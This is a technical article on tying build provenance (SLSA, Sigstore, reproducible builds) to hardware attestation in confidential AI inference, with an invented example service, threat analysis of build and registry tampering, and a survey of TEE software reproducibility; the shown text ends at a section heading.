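# Linking build provenance to hardware attestation in confidential AI inference

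## What the chain must prove and which parts it has

Confidential AI inference means running an AI model inside a hardware-protected environment on a server, so that neither the company that operates the service nor the cloud provider that owns the machine can read users' prompts or the model's answers. Before sending anything, a client (such as an app or another company's server) can ask the machine for a statement, signed by the processor, that identifies the software loaded there by its hash, a long number computed from the software's bytes. Comparing hashes shows whether two machines started with the same software, but not what the software does or which source code it was compiled from.

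The client must establish whether the machine that reads the user's prompt will run only code that someone could have reviewed. Showing this requires a chain of records that leads from published source code through a build to an image, from the image to the hash that the client should expect, and from that hash to the signed statement and the encrypted connection. If one record is missing, the others still pass their separate checks, but the user has less assurance than those checks suggest.

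### Why AI providers want this

Most privacy commitments from AI companies are promises about how the company will behave. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), for example, OpenAI promises not to keep eligible customers' prompts or responses after it has processed a request, but customers have few ways to check whether it does.

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, describes three parties who would each like firmer assurances. The data owner wants prompts and answers hidden from everyone else. The model owner wants the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, hidden from the cloud provider. The cloud provider wants to host both and assure the other two parties that it can read neither. For models whose theft would be dangerous, the white paper cites a RAND report that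 strongly recommends confidential computing. The report's condition is that the code inside the protected environment be prespecified, audited and signed, which already requires a good part of the chain.

Tetali, head of OpenAI's Private Stack team, argues in the 2026 USENIX talk *Improving Safety with Privacy* that such technology gives stronger and more auditable guarantees than policy alone, and counts trust boundaries and software updates among the open challenges. Updates complicate the chain because a new release can change every hash from the source onward. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* that the company later announced, on November 25, a pilot with a small group of business customers on what it calls attested confidential environments.

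### The terms

A *digest* is a fixed-length cryptographic hash that identifies a file, image or document by its exact bytes. Changing a single bit changes the digest, and with a sound hash function, nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same digest. A *signature* is a value that the holder of a private key computes from a document and that anyone with the matching public key can check. It shows who signed the document and that the document has not changed since, but not that its contents are true.

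A *trusted execution environment* (TEE) is a processor feature that isolates code and data from the machine's operator and can prove what code the machine loaded. The host's operating system cannot read the memory inside it. A *confidential VM* is a whole virtual machine run inside a TEE; AMD's version is SEV-SNP and Intel's is TDX. An ordinary inference server can run in a confidential VM with few changes, but the *trusted computing base*, all the hardware and software that must behave correctly for the guarantee to hold, is larger because it includes the VM's operating system.

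The *launch measurement* is the digest the processor computes over what the host loads into a confidential VM at start. It excludes software that arrives later, which a *runtime measurement register* can cover. Software extends this register with further digests after the processor has measured the VM's initial memory. The *attestation report* is the hardware-signed statement that contains the measurements. It also has a 64-byte field called *report data*, which the guest (the software inside the VM) fills in, typically with the hash of a key or with a nonce, a random number used once.

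*Build provenance* is a signed record of which source, inputs and build system produced an artifact. The usual format comes from SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry specification that also grades how far a reader can trust the record. According to *Where SLSA fits*, part of a guide to deploying containers in confidential VMs, the record contains the source repository and commit, the build environment with its tool versions, checksums of the dependencies, and the digest of the output.

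A *reference value* is the expected measurement, which a verifier compares with the one in the report. It must come from a source other than the machine being tested. A *transparency log* is a public append-only record in which anyone can detect whether an entry has been removed or altered. If clients accept only logged releases, an operator cannot give one user a special version without leaving a record in the log, although someone still has to inspect the log to find it. *OpenPcc* (2026), a prototype for confidential inference on Intel TDX and NVIDIA H100 hardware, combines verifiable software logs with attestation of both the CPU and the GPU. Apple logs the production images of its Private Cloud Compute.

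### What each record establishes

The attestation report shows what the host loaded and that genuine hardware measured it. Provenance shows where an artifact came from. Neither shows whether the code is good. A model server that copies every prompt to a public storage bucket can have valid provenance and a valid attestation report, and only a person or tool that examines the source will find the fault.

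*Where SLSA fits* limits provenance to the application and excludes the kernel, the firmware, the hypervisor and the processor's own modules. That is a little too strict, because a team that builds its own kernel can record provenance for it too. Firmware is harder because the cloud provider usually controls it and, as the guide notes, most providers do not publish reproducible builds (builds that anyone can repeat from the same inputs to get the same bytes). A client may therefore get a firmware measurement with no source to compare it to.

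The same guide recommends hashing the provenance document and placing the hash in report data, so that the processor's signature covers it too. But the guest fills in that field, so a malicious guest can copy in the hash of somebody else's genuine provenance document, and the processor will still sign it. The hash is useful evidence only after the client has recognized the launch measurement as belonging to software that fills in the field correctly.

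Engineers also use the word "attestation" in two ways. In work on TEEs it means a hardware-signed statement about a running machine, but in work on software supply chains it means any signed statement about an artifact, including provenance in SLSA's documents. "The image has an attestation" can mean that a build server signed a record last month or that a processor signed a measurement a second ago. From here on, "attestation" alone has the hardware meaning, and "provenance" means the build record.

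*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, published by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) as RFC 9334, provides a standard vocabulary for the parties to the exchange. An *attester* produces evidence about itself, a *verifier* appraises the evidence against reference values, and a *relying party* uses the result to make a decision. In confidential inference, the attester is the confidential VM and the relying party is the client, which decides whether to send the prompt. The client can also be the verifier, since the architecture lets one entity hold several roles. If the client hands the report to an outside verification service instead, it has to trust that service's answer, and a service run by the operator would add very little assurance.

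### The links, in order

The example throughout is an invented service whose operator offers a chat model on confidential VMs rented from a cloud. The current release is VM image version 7, which the operator's build system produced from source commit 4f2a. The model server, which loads the model and answers prompts, is a container with digest 91c0. When the VM starts, the processor computes the launch measurement 7be3. These hashes are made up and shortened; real ones are 40 to 96 hexadecimal characters long.

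| Link | What it connects | In the invented service |
|---|---|---|
| Source commit | The code reviewers read, to one fixed version | 4f2a |
| Build | That version, to the files made from it | Provenance that names 4f2a as the source |
| Image digest | The build's output, to the exact bytes in use | 91c0 for the container, and a digest for image version 7 |
| Expected measurement | The image, to the value the processor should compute | 7be3, as a reference value |
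| Signed report | The expected value, to a running machine | 7be3, inside an attestation report |
| Encrypted session | That machine, to the client's own connection | A public key whose hash is in report data |

Without a fixed source commit, the operator can show reviewers clean code and build from something else, or edit the code after the review. Who can read the source also matters. Pattern Labs and Anthropic distinguish shared source, which the model owner and the cloud provider can both audit, from open source, which the data owner can audit too. With shared source, a chat service user has to trust the word of the two companies supplying the service.

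An attacker gains the most for the least effort by tampering with the build. Code added on the build server never appears in the repository, and the later steps still match. The digest and the measurement both derive from the altered image, and the processor signs that measurement. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that if the operator alone controls the build, the data owner cannot be sure that the operator has not added a way to reveal the data. They also cite a 2016 Black Hat talk on SGX, an earlier Intel TEE, which showed that enclave build utilities came from the vendor's website over unencrypted HTTP, so anyone with enough network access could have put malware into them. Provenance from a build that used those tools could list the right commit even though the output contained malware.

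An image digest protects against the registry, the server that stores and distributes images. If the VM requests its container by a name such as "model-server, version 7", whoever controls the registry can put different bytes under that name. The provenance for 91c0 would still be valid, but it would describe a file that no longer runs. The VM therefore has to request 91c0 by digest, and that digest has to come from a configuration that the measurements cover.

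Without an expected measurement, the client has nothing to compare with the measurement in a genuine report, and a confidential VM running an attacker's image also gets a valid report. The digest of the image file can't serve as the expected measurement, because the processor hashes what the host places in the VM's memory at start. Somebody has to compute the expected measurement, 7be3, from the image. How the client gets 7be3 matters just as much, because if it fetches the value from the operator at each connection, the operator can give one targeted user a different value. In *confidential processing*, jer and extro (2026) describe how their small company includes the reference values for its journaling software's cloud service in the open-source release on the user's device, so the company cannot change them without visibly shipping everyone a new release.

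If the signed report is missing, the host can run version 7 exactly as the reviewers approved it, but in an ordinary VM, and read the prompts out of its memory. An old report is nearly as bad as none, so the client should supply a fresh nonce for the machine to include. For AI inference, a report on the CPU alone is also not enough, because prompts and weights pass through a GPU. The client that jer and extro describe checks AMD's signature on the processor's report, a fresh signed statement of what the machine booted, and the GPU's evidence against NVIDIA's root certificates. It also refuses processor firmware below a minimum level, and it sends nothing if any check fails.

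The last link is the encrypted session. Without it, the prompt can leak even if every other link holds. The host can forward an honest VM's report but offer its own key for the connection. The client then verifies the report, finds 7be3, and encrypts the prompt to the host. To prevent this, the VM generates a key pair inside the TEE and binds the public key to the report, and the client encrypts only to that key. *Mind the Trust Gap* (Biderman, Narayan and Ré, 2025) describes a similar chat protocol, with a one-time key exchange between client and enclave, attestation of an H100 GPU, and encrypted, signed messages with nonces to prevent replay. A missing key binding is easy to overlook in testing because, as *Where SLSA fits* warns, a report with empty report data still verifies, even though it binds nothing about the application. Some services also decrypt traffic at an ordinary front end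 before forwarding it to the TEE, which gives the provider the prompts however secure the TEE is.

### Whom the client distrusts, and whom it must trust

Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume an attacker with complete control of everything outside the TEE, including the host machine, the network and the storage, and they have each party treat the others as attackers. For the invented service that puts four parties under suspicion:

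- the cloud host, which starts the VM and chooses what to load into it
- the service operator, who writes the code and could be dishonest, hacked or under a court order
- the build system, which could produce something other than what the source describes
- the registry, which could deliver something other than what the build produced

Distrust here means designing the chain so that if any of the four cheats, the client's check fails or the cheating at least leaves public evidence.

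The client must still trust some other parties. The chip maker designs the circuitry that measures the VM and vouches for the keys that sign the reports, so an attacker who stole a signing key could forge a report for any software. The client expresses this trust by storing the maker's root certificate, and if the machine has a GPU, the client usually has to trust a second maker. The client also depends on the reviewers of the source. If nobody competent has read commit 4f2a, even a complete chain leads back to code that is available to read but unreviewed. Finally, the client program itself must perform the check, and an operator who ships the app can also ship an update that skips it.

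The cloud host fits neither group neatly. The design removes the need to trust the host's software and its administrators' logins, but even with every link in place, some trust in its physical security remains because the server is in its building. Birkholz and colleagues observe that physical possession of a device makes a number of attacks possible, so a verifier may want to accept only particular devices rather than everything a manufacturer has made. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list physical attacks among the risks inherent in the hardware. They quote the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body, whose stated aim is only that reading a TEE's contents should not be "an economically or logically viable attack" for whoever runs the platform.

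## Recording how each image was built

To connect container 91c0 to commit 4f2a, a client needs provenance that the build's own steps could not have written. SLSA, now at version 1.2, specifies what the provenance should contain and what a build platform must do to make it trustworthy.

### From a build run to a signed record

A developer or an automatic trigger starts a workflow on a hosted build platform, such as GitHub Actions. The workflow is a file of build instructions that usually sits in the repository. SLSA divides the platform into a *control plane* and a *build environment*. The control plane, run by the platform's administrators, reads the build request, fetches the source and starts the build environment. There, the customer's steps compile and package the software, and they can run any commands, including ones that download more code. When the steps finish, the control plane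 writes the provenance.

The recommended format is an in-toto statement. In-toto is an open framework for signed claims about software, and its statements have a *subject*, which identifies one or more files by digest, and a *predicate*, which holds the claims about them. SLSA defines a predicate for builds. For the model server the statement would look roughly like this, with invented values and with short labels where the real type fields hold web addresses:

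```
{
  "_type": "in-toto statement v1",
  "subject": [
    { "name": "model-server", "digest": { "sha256": "91c0" } }
  ],
  "predicateType": "SLSA provenance v1",
  "predicate": {
    "buildDefinition": {
      "buildType": "hosted workflow v1",
      "externalParameters": {
        "repository": "example/chat-service",
        "branch": "main",
        "workflow": "release.yml"
      },
      "resolvedDependencies": [
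        { "uri": "example/chat-service", "digest": { "gitCommit": "4f2a" } }
      ]
    },
    "runDetails": {
      "builder": { "id": "example-builder/hosted" },
      "metadata": { "invocationId": "run-118" }
    }
  }
}
```

The digest under `subject` ties the record to the exact bytes of 91c0. `predicateType` identifies the format of the provenance data, and `buildType` identifies the kind of build, which determines how to interpret the parameters. `externalParameters` holds the values that the person starting the build could choose, here the repository, the branch and the workflow file. `resolvedDependencies` lists what the build fetched, including commit 4f2a, because SLSA treats source code as another input. `builder.id` represents the build platform, including every person and machine that a reader must trust to have run the build faithfully. `invocationId` identifies the single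 run, which is useful mainly after an incident. VM image version 7 has its own statement, whose subject is the digest of the image file.

The record lists the commit among the build's resolved dependencies. SLSA requires only best effort in completing that list, and at Build level 2 it lets the customer's build steps fill it in, so a verifier who relies on commit 4f2a should find out who wrote the entry. On GitHub, the commit also appears in the signing certificate, which the build steps cannot edit. SLSA also lets the build steps report the output digest, at every level, but a malicious build in another repository gains nothing by claiming to have produced 91c0, because its record names the wrong repository.

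The build job then signs the statement. A long-lived signing key would be a target for theft, so many projects use Sigstore, a free service that ties signatures to identities instead of stored keys. The job requests an identity token from the platform, a short signed message naming the repository, workflow and commit. It generates a new key pair and sends the public key and token to Sigstore's certificate authority, which returns a certificate valid for about ten minutes. The job signs the statement, discards the private key, and submits the signature to Rekor, Sigstore's transparency log. The log entry is timestamped, so a verifier can confirm a year later that the signing happened while the certificate was valid. The operator can also check the log for signatures in its name that it did not make. But for private repositories, GitHub runs its own Sigstore instance without a public log, so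 an operator with closed source code loses that benefit unless it publishes the records some other way.

Generating signed provenance takes a few lines of configuration. In an example workflow from GitHub, one job checks out the source, runs `make our-app`, and then calls an action (a reusable build step) that generates and signs the provenance. The job needs permission to request an identity token. Because the build command runs in the same job, a malicious dependency that executes during `make` could request a token too. SLSA's highest build level is designed to prevent this kind of weakness.

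### What each level stops

Build level 1 requires only that provenance exists. The provenance doesn't have to be signed and is trivial to forge, but it does catch mistakes, such as a release built from a commit that never reached the shared repository.

At level 2, the build runs on a hosted platform, which generates and signs the record. If someone swaps the container in the registry, its digest no longer matches the one listed in the record's subject. If someone edits the record to change the repository, the signature no longer verifies. SLSA's example is the attack on Codecov, a code-testing company. An attacker used leaked credentials to upload a malicious file to the storage bucket from which users downloaded the software. Provenance would have shown that the file did not come from the expected build.

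Level 3 covers tampering during the build. The platform must isolate builds from each other, even within one project, and must keep its signing secrets away from the customer's build steps. Without isolation, an attacker's build could wait on the same machine and swap the next build's source files, leave behind a malicious copy of `make`, or plant a poisoned file in a shared cache. The record for 91c0 would then correctly name 4f2a while the container held something else.

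SLSA level 3 guarantees only that a build set up in good faith runs without interference. The build can still download anything or send work to a machine outside the platform's boundary. The level also applies to one artifact at a time, so an image at level 3 can contain a kernel with no provenance. SLSA has no single level for an artifact together with its dependencies.

*Where SLSA fits* goes too far when it tells readers that at level 3 an attacker who compromises a developer's machine cannot get a backdoor into a shipped artifact. The attacker could push the backdoor to the repository under the developer's name, and a level 3 platform would build it and sign an accurate record. Version 1.2, which SLSA (2025) released in November of that year as backwards compatible with 1.1, addresses this with a separate *Source track*. It grades how a commit came to exist:

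- Source level 1 requires a version control system.
- Source level 2 requires a history that nobody can rewrite, tags that nobody can move, and signed source provenance showing who changed what and when.
- Source level 3 requires the hosting system to enforce the organization's own rules continuously, for example that every change passes its tests.
- Source level 4 requires two trusted people to review every change to a protected branch.

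For the chat service, Source level 4 would give a client evidence that two people approved the code in 4f2a, but not that they read it. SLSA's list of threats it does not address includes reviewers who approve without looking, reviewers who collude, and malicious changes that look harmless. The continuity rule helps against a repository administrator who switches off review, pushes a change and switches review back on, because any commit that lands during the gap resets the record of that control. This assumes that the hosting system prevents its own administrators from abusing their access.

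More fundamentally, SLSA is designed for a different adversary from the one in confidential inference. In its model for checking provenance, the adversary can start builds and publish to the registry, but cannot write to the source repository and has no inside access to trusted systems. A client of the chat service suspects the operator, who owns the repository and may also own the build system. SLSA explicitly does not address a producer who ships malicious software on purpose. It at least forces the malicious code into public view if the software is open source, but offers no such protection if the source is closed. Provenance is therefore much more useful to the client if a company other than the operator runs the build platform and someone independent of the operator can read the source.

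### A signature needs a policy

An attacker could copy the chat service's public repository, add one line that sends every prompt elsewhere, and build the result on GitHub under their own account. Sigstore would issue them a certificate, and the signature on the provenance would verify. The provenance would correctly list the attacker's repository as the source, but a verifier that checks only the signature would still accept it.

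Verification should begin with the mechanical checks. The verifier confirms the signature, compares the subject's digest with the file it actually has, checks the format, and looks up the signing key and `builder.id` in its own list of trusted builders. That list also sets the highest level it will credit to each builder, so a platform that claims level 3 may count only as level 2. Then the verifier compares the contents with what it expects for this particular package. For 91c0 the policy could be:

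| Requirement | Expected value | What could get through without it |
|---|---|---|
| Repository | example/chat-service | A build from the attacker's copy |
| Commit | 4f2a | Any other commit in the right repository, reviewed or not |
| Branch | main | A build from an experimental branch with no review rules |
| Workflow | release.yml | A debugging workflow that writes prompts to a log |
| Builder | example-builder/hosted | A build on a weaker platform that the attacker can tamper with |

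The policy should also reject any unrecognized parameter. One of SLSA's examples is a workflow that accepts compiler flags from whoever starts it, which lets an attacker inject malicious behavior into the binary without changing the source.

The commit is the strictest requirement in the table. If reviewers have approved exactly commit 4f2a, checking the branch as well adds little for this release. Many package ecosystems leave the commit out because it changes with every version and somebody would have to update the policy each time. That work seems worth doing for confidential inference, since the client wants to know that reviewers read this exact code, not just code from the same team. SLSA suggests requiring two parties for any change to the policy, but if both work for the operator, the policy doesn't protect the client from the operator.

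A malicious package can have valid provenance, as attacks on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, have shown. *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (Socket, 2026) reports ten malicious versions of a code generator, all with valid provenance. *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) describes another compromised package, whose valid provenance came from npm's trusted publishing, which lets an approved workflow upload packages without a stored password. If an attacker gets malicious code into an official workflow, the platform will record the right repository, workflow and builder, and a policy that checks only those would accept the result. Requiring a reviewed commit would stop an attacker who had to add a commit, but not malicious code that arrived through a dependency downloaded during the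 build.

### Confidential Containers as a worked case

Confidential Containers is an open-source project that runs containers inside TEEs under Kubernetes, the standard software for managing containers across many machines. In a February 2025 post, Confidential Containers reported that it had reached Build level 2, using GitHub's ready-made provenance action. Three of its seven listed components had provenance:

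- kata-containers, which supplies the small VM around each workload and the agent inside it
- guest-components, which includes the software that obtains attestation reports
- cloud-api-adaptor, whose provenance covers a complete VM disk image

The other four, enclave-cc, the operator, trustee and trustee-operator, were marked "TBD". The post's table was unchanged when the project last edited the page on February 23, 2026, although the operator's row was already out of date. Confidential Containers had archived the operator's repository on February 1, 2026 and replaced it with a Helm chart, an installation package for Kubernetes, which has no row in the table.

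The components with provenance supply much of what runs inside the VM, where the prompts are. For a service on confidential VMs, Trustee is probably the most serious gap in provenance. It runs outside the VM, checks attestation reports and releases secrets to the machines that pass, so somebody who tampered with its build could make it accept any report. According to the post, the project also relies in some deployments on upstream suppliers, such as the Fedora Linux distribution, for legitimate files.

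The same post describes a real check. A configuration file specifies kata-containers by the tag 3.13.0, which resolves to a Git commit beginning 2777b13d. The registry stores the agent built from that commit under a name that contains the commit hash, and that name resolves to an image digest beginning c127db93. The registry also holds the provenance for that digest. Given the digest and the expected repository and commit, a script confirms that the project's official runners built the image from the main branch, using the source and workflow in that commit. The build tool then downloads the image by digest, so it gets the exact image the script checked. In the project's published example, however, the script runs only if the variable `VERIFY_PROVENANCE` is set to "yes".

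Digests matter at that last step because a tag can be moved to a different image. If the build tool checked c127db93 and then downloaded "3.13.0", it could receive an image that nobody had checked. The first step has a similar weakness. If someone moved the Git tag to another commit on the main branch, the script would treat that commit as the expected one and could approve an image built from it. The configuration entry for guest-components avoids this by giving a full commit hash instead of a version number.

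Movable tags are common elsewhere in the project. In release notes reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, Trustee's maintainers warn that the Kubernetes files shipped with version 0.12.0 refer to the latest images rather than that release's images. The new Helm chart from Confidential Containers also selects its installer image by tag by default. The installer runs on the host, which the client already doesn't trust, and a change to the VM it sets up should alter the launch measurement. The danger is that an operator calculates the reference value from whatever the tag delivered, which would make a substituted image the expected one.

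Build steps have the same problem. GitHub's example calls its actions by tags such as `v4` and `v1`. *Re-Enabled GitHub Actions Expose Thousands of Repositories to Mini Shai-Hulud* (Zanki, 2026) reports that two compromised actions came back online in September with their malicious tags intact, which exposed thousands of repositories that depended on them. A workflow that called a clean version by its commit hash would have used that version regardless of the tags.

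### Every part that needs a record

Provenance for 91c0 covers only the model server, but a prompt passes through a lot of other software on its way there and back. Each of the following can read prompts or weaken the protection around them.

| Part | What it does in the VM | Who usually builds it |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware | Runs first and starts the kernel | The cloud provider, or the operator if the cloud allows it |
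| Kernel | Controls memory, devices and every other program | A Linux distribution, Kata Containers or the operator |
| Initial filesystem | Prepares the machine and mounts the main filesystem | The same party as the kernel |
| Root filesystem | Holds the system's libraries, services and agents | The operator, largely from a distribution's packages |
| Containers | Run the model server and its helper programs | The operator and outside projects |
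| GPU driver | Moves prompts and weights to and from the GPU | NVIDIA, for its own GPUs |

NVIDIA's documentation gives an idea of how many suppliers this involves. Its *Release Notes* for confidential containers specify versions of OVMF (an open-source VM firmware), Kata Containers, the QEMU virtual machine software and NVIDIA's own GPU Operator. QEMU is not in the table because it runs on the host. NVIDIA's deployment instructions take the guest's kernel and initial filesystem from Kata's installation package. The GPU driver is listed separately, as "R580 TRD 3", among the tested versions in NVIDIA's *Early Access* guide. These are version names, so an operator still has to record the digest of each file and look for provenance that matches it.

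When the operator assembles image version 7, the provenance should list the kernel and other inputs by digest, so that a verifier can check the provenance of each in turn. Some inputs will have no provenance. The operator can then build the input itself, accept the supplier's signature, which shows who released a file but not what source it came from, or tell clients about the gap. The checking also has to stop at some point, because the compiler was itself built by a compiler. SLSA has a draft *Dependency track* that would record how a producer brings in outside packages and, at its highest level, prevent a hostile package from altering that record. According to SLSA's *Current activities*, the design responds to the Shai-Hulud worm on npm.

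### When the platform signs a false record

A compromised build platform can record commit 4f2a in the provenance while building something else, and every check in the policy would still pass. SLSA's example is the SolarWinds attack, in which intruders compromised the build platform and installed an implant that injected malicious behavior during each build. Level 3 does not cover a compromise of the platform, whether by an outsider or an administrator. An engineer who can log in to build machines to fix problems can also alter a build in progress.

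Platforms are attractive targets for this reason. SLSA's *Build Environment track* notes that they have privileged access to customers' secrets and to provenance signing, and that their many layers make them very hard to secure. SLSA advises consumers to assess a platform before trusting it by asking, for example, how many employees have privileged access and whether sensitive actions need two people's approval. The platform's owner may answer these questions itself or hire an auditor, and nobody has to publish the evidence given to the auditor. A client may therefore see a claim of level 3 with little evidence to support it.

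The *Build Environment track* is still a draft. It would add hardware evidence about the machine that runs the build, including a check of the machine's initial state against known good values. Until the track is finished, a client who does not want to rely on the platform alone needs either a reproducible build or an attested build, in which a TEE signs the record.

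## Proving that the binary came from the source

There are three ways to check a build without trusting the platform. An independent party can repeat the build and compare the bytes. The operator can run the build inside a TEE, where the processor signs a record of the inputs and outputs. Or the compiler can run inside software that produces a mathematical proof of what the compiler did.

| Method | What the verifier does | Cost to the verifier | Trust that remains |
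|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducible build | Repeats the build from 4f2a and compares the result with 91c0 | A full build with exactly the same tools | The compiler and the verifier's own machine |
| Attested build | Checks a hardware signature and compares a few digests | Very little | The chip maker, the software that ran the build, and the compiler |
| Zero-knowledge compilation | Checks a proof | About 50 seconds per small source file in a 2026 prototype | The proof system, the code that implements it, and the compiler |

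### Repeating the build

To check the model server, a rebuilder fetches commit 4f2a, installs the same compiler and dependencies, runs the same commands and hashes the result. If the digest is 91c0, the published container matches that source, regardless of who built it or how well they secured their servers. TEEs need this check because, without it, a software vendor can supply the reference value of a malicious binary, and users can confirm only that the binary is the vendor's (slides from the open-source conference FOSDEM, 2024).

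Two builds have to match byte for byte. If they differ only in an embedded date, they can behave identically, but their digests will look unrelated. A verifier then can't tell whether the difference is a date or a backdoor without analyzing both files.

Most users will never rebuild the software to check its measurements. *They don't care about this* (Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues, 2026) suggests having a few skilled people rebuild it and publish the measurements they get. The client then has to trust that at least some of those people are honest and keep up with new releases.

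Ordinary builds seldom give the same bytes twice, because they pick up details of the machine and the moment. The usual causes have known cures:

| What varies | How it gets into the output | Cure |
|---|---|---|
| Time | The C macro `__DATE__`, archives and Python bytecode files record when the build ran | Set `SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH`, a variable that many tools read instead of the clock, to the commit's date |
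| Paths | The macro `__FILE__` and debugging symbols record the build directory | Build in a fixed directory, or remap the path with GCC's `-ffile-prefix-map` option |
| File order | Different filesystems list the same directory in different orders | Sort the list before processing it |
| Machine identity | The Linux kernel records the user and host that compiled it | Set both to fixed names |
| Dependencies | `apt install` fetches whatever version is current that day | Pin every input by digest, and keep copies in case one disappears |
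| Leftovers | Package managers leave logs and caches in the image | Delete them in the build step that creates them |
| Secrets | The build creates a new key, certificate or signature | Deliver keys after launch, and sign outside the part that others must reproduce |

Builds that include secrets usually need a design change to be reproducible. Wilde and colleagues describe versions of the NGINX web server and the MongoDB database for SGX that generate a certificate during the build. The launch measurement covers the certificate, so every build has a new measurement. The software could instead receive its certificate after it passes attestation. Signatures are also hard to reproduce. *Attestable Builds* (Hugenroth, Lins and colleagues, 2025) notes that typical signature algorithms can leak the private key if their random inputs become predictable. Some schemes, such as Ed25519, avoid that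 problem, but an outside rebuilder still can't reproduce the signature without the key.

Finding the cause of a mismatch can take longer than fixing it. In *Bitwise-Reproducible Kernel Builds for the WhatsApp TEE*, Meta engineer Lilly (2026) describes a systematic way to find such causes. Lilly built the Linux kernel twice, hashed every object file (the compiler's output for one piece of source) and compared the two lists. Each differing file pointed to a cause, such as an embedded archive of kernel headers or a signing key that the build generated afresh each time. After several rounds, all of the roughly 4,800 object files matched, and so did the finished kernels. Lilly achieved this partly by disabling features, including kernel module signing, so a production kernel that depends on signed modules would need another solution. The experiment also used the upstream kernel without Meta's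 own patches, so it doesn't yet let outsiders check the kernel in WhatsApp's TEE.

Container images, the form in which the chat service ships its model server, are rarely reproducible by default. In *It's Not Just Timestamps*, Solarin (2026) sampled 2,000 GitHub repositories with a Dockerfile, the file of instructions for building an image. Of these, 1,123 produced an image. Solarin built each of those twice, and only 30 (2.7%) gave identical images. Fixing the timestamps with Docker's own tooling made another 209 (18.6%) identical, and the other 884 still differed. Of the reports on the remaining mismatches, 43% showed differences in system logs, 37% in caches or databases, and 20% in compiled files.

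Solarin ran both builds on the same platform, which is an easier test than a client's auditor would face a year later. The template Dockerfile that Solarin recommends cleans up logs and caches, but it selects its base image by a movable tag and installs system packages without fixing their versions. A build run months later therefore probably wouldn't match the original, even though two builds run on the same afternoon could.

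The rebuilding service of Debian, a large Linux distribution, reproduced over 98% of packages on every processor architecture, according to Linuxiac's *Debian Now Blocks Non-Reproducible Packages from Testing*. The service reads a file from the original build that records the build environment. In May 2026, Gevers (2026), in *bits from the release team*, announced that Debian would keep new packages that could not be reproduced, and updates that break reproducibility, out of its next release. In a follow-up, *Re*, Gevers (2026) allows for exceptions on request. Debian took twelve years to produce its first fully reproducible image, according to Hugenroth and colleagues. An operator who assembles image version 7 from Debian packages can benefit from that work, but the assembly step has to be reproducible as well.

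### How often TEE software reproduces

Wilde and colleagues tested how often an outsider can rebuild software made for TEEs and get the right measurement. They started with 232 applications from a public list of open-source SGX projects and 35 products from the Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud marketplaces. They kept software that runs in a TEE or contributes code to one, that a customer can buy without first talking to the vendor, and that was still active, meaning it had a commit after January 2020, had not been archived by the end of 2025 and carried no warning against production use. This left 115 deployments, with an application counted once for each TEE it supports.

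Of these, 88 (77%) failed before any build began because they did not offer both source code and a reference to compare a rebuild with, either a measurement or a release binary to derive one from. (The paper's abstract gives 80%, which doesn't match this count.) Fifty-nine of the 88 published their source but no reference.

The researchers then tried to rebuild the other 27. Two would not compile because dependencies were no longer available. Seven gave the right measurement from the public instructions alone, and three more did so after the developers supplied missing details. For CCF, a Microsoft framework for shared ledgers, the missing detail was the name of the build directory. Gramine, which runs ordinary programs inside SGX, had instructions for Ubuntu 22.04, but its developers had built the release on Debian 11. MarbleRun's developers had not disclosed part of the build configuration.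 In total, ten of the 115 deployments (8.7%) were reproducible.

None of the 31 academic projects reproduced. Wilde and colleagues left them out when they compared the remaining 84 by TEE and by build system:

| Group | Deployments | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| **By TEE** | | |
| SGX | 65 | 6 (9.2%) |
| SEV-SNP | 14 | 4 (28.6%) |
| TDX | 3 | 0 |
| Unspecified | 2 | 0 |
| **By build system** | | |
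| Nix, Bazel or Yocto | 7 | 3 (42.9%) |
| Prebuilt Docker image | 9 | 2 (22.2%) |
| Dockerfile | 11 | 2 (18.2%) |
| Unspecified | 57 | 3 (5.3%) |

Nix, Bazel and Yocto are build tools that make developers fix their inputs in advance. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gave p = 0.012 for the build systems, so differences this large would be unlikely if the choice of tool were unrelated to reproducibility. For the TEEs, it gave p = 0.099, which is above the usual significance threshold of 0.05.

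Wilde and colleagues conclude from this that the problem is independent of the TEE. That seems too strong, since a test with 14 SEV-SNP deployments and three TDX ones could easily miss a real difference. The result for build systems is firmer, but teams that already care about reproducibility are more likely to choose Nix, so switching tools may help less than the table suggests. The sample is small for AI inference, because services like the one in the example run on confidential VMs and only 18 of the 115 deployments did, including academic ones.

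The study examined versions of Secret Network, a blockchain platform that promises private smart contracts, for all three TEEs. Its developers sign the SGX version with a key they don't disclose, so nobody else can reproduce it. The newer SEV-SNP version came with instructions, and the researchers' rebuild matched its launch measurement. TDX reports a launch measurement and four runtime measurement registers. The launch measurement and one register matched, but the other three registers did not. The researchers thought incomplete instructions were unlikely to explain the mismatch, because they had used the same command on the released and rebuilt versions. The developers did not reply to them. A TDX client therefore has to either ignore those three registers, and whatever they cover, or trust the developers' values.

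In eleven cases the researchers never learned why a build failed to match. They examined one of them closely: Mystikos, which runs Linux programs in SGX. They recovered the original build directory from the published binary and rebuilt in it, but the measurement still didn't match. Changing the filesystem changed the binary again. Without the original developers' help, an outsider may never find the remaining difference. In one project, Ternoa, even the developers no longer knew all the dependencies.

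Wilde and colleagues interviewed 12 maintainers of SGX projects, half in academia and half in industry, to learn why so few projects reproduce. Only one called reproducibility a priority, and that project treats a failure to reproduce as a reason to hold back a release. Eight said it had little or no priority. Seven took "reproducibility" to mean that others could replicate published results, and only three described getting the same binary from the same source. Six cited limited control over the build environment, the most common difficulty. One maintainer said that companies "know this is a problem, but they don't care about this".

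The work needed to make a build reproducible doesn't look prohibitive. One team spent five to six weeks of a single employee's time making an existing project reproducible, and another maintainer estimated that reproducibility had taken 5 to 10% of the development budget over the years. That maintainer's company sells reproducibility as a feature, but finds that customers lose interest once they learn what verification involves. Four SEV-SNP deployments in the same study were reproduced without any help from their developers, although another interviewee thought the larger software stacks of confidential VMs made reproducibility virtually impossible. Only 12 interviews came from 62 invitations, so the answers suggest reasons but can't show how common each one is.

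### Building inside a TEE

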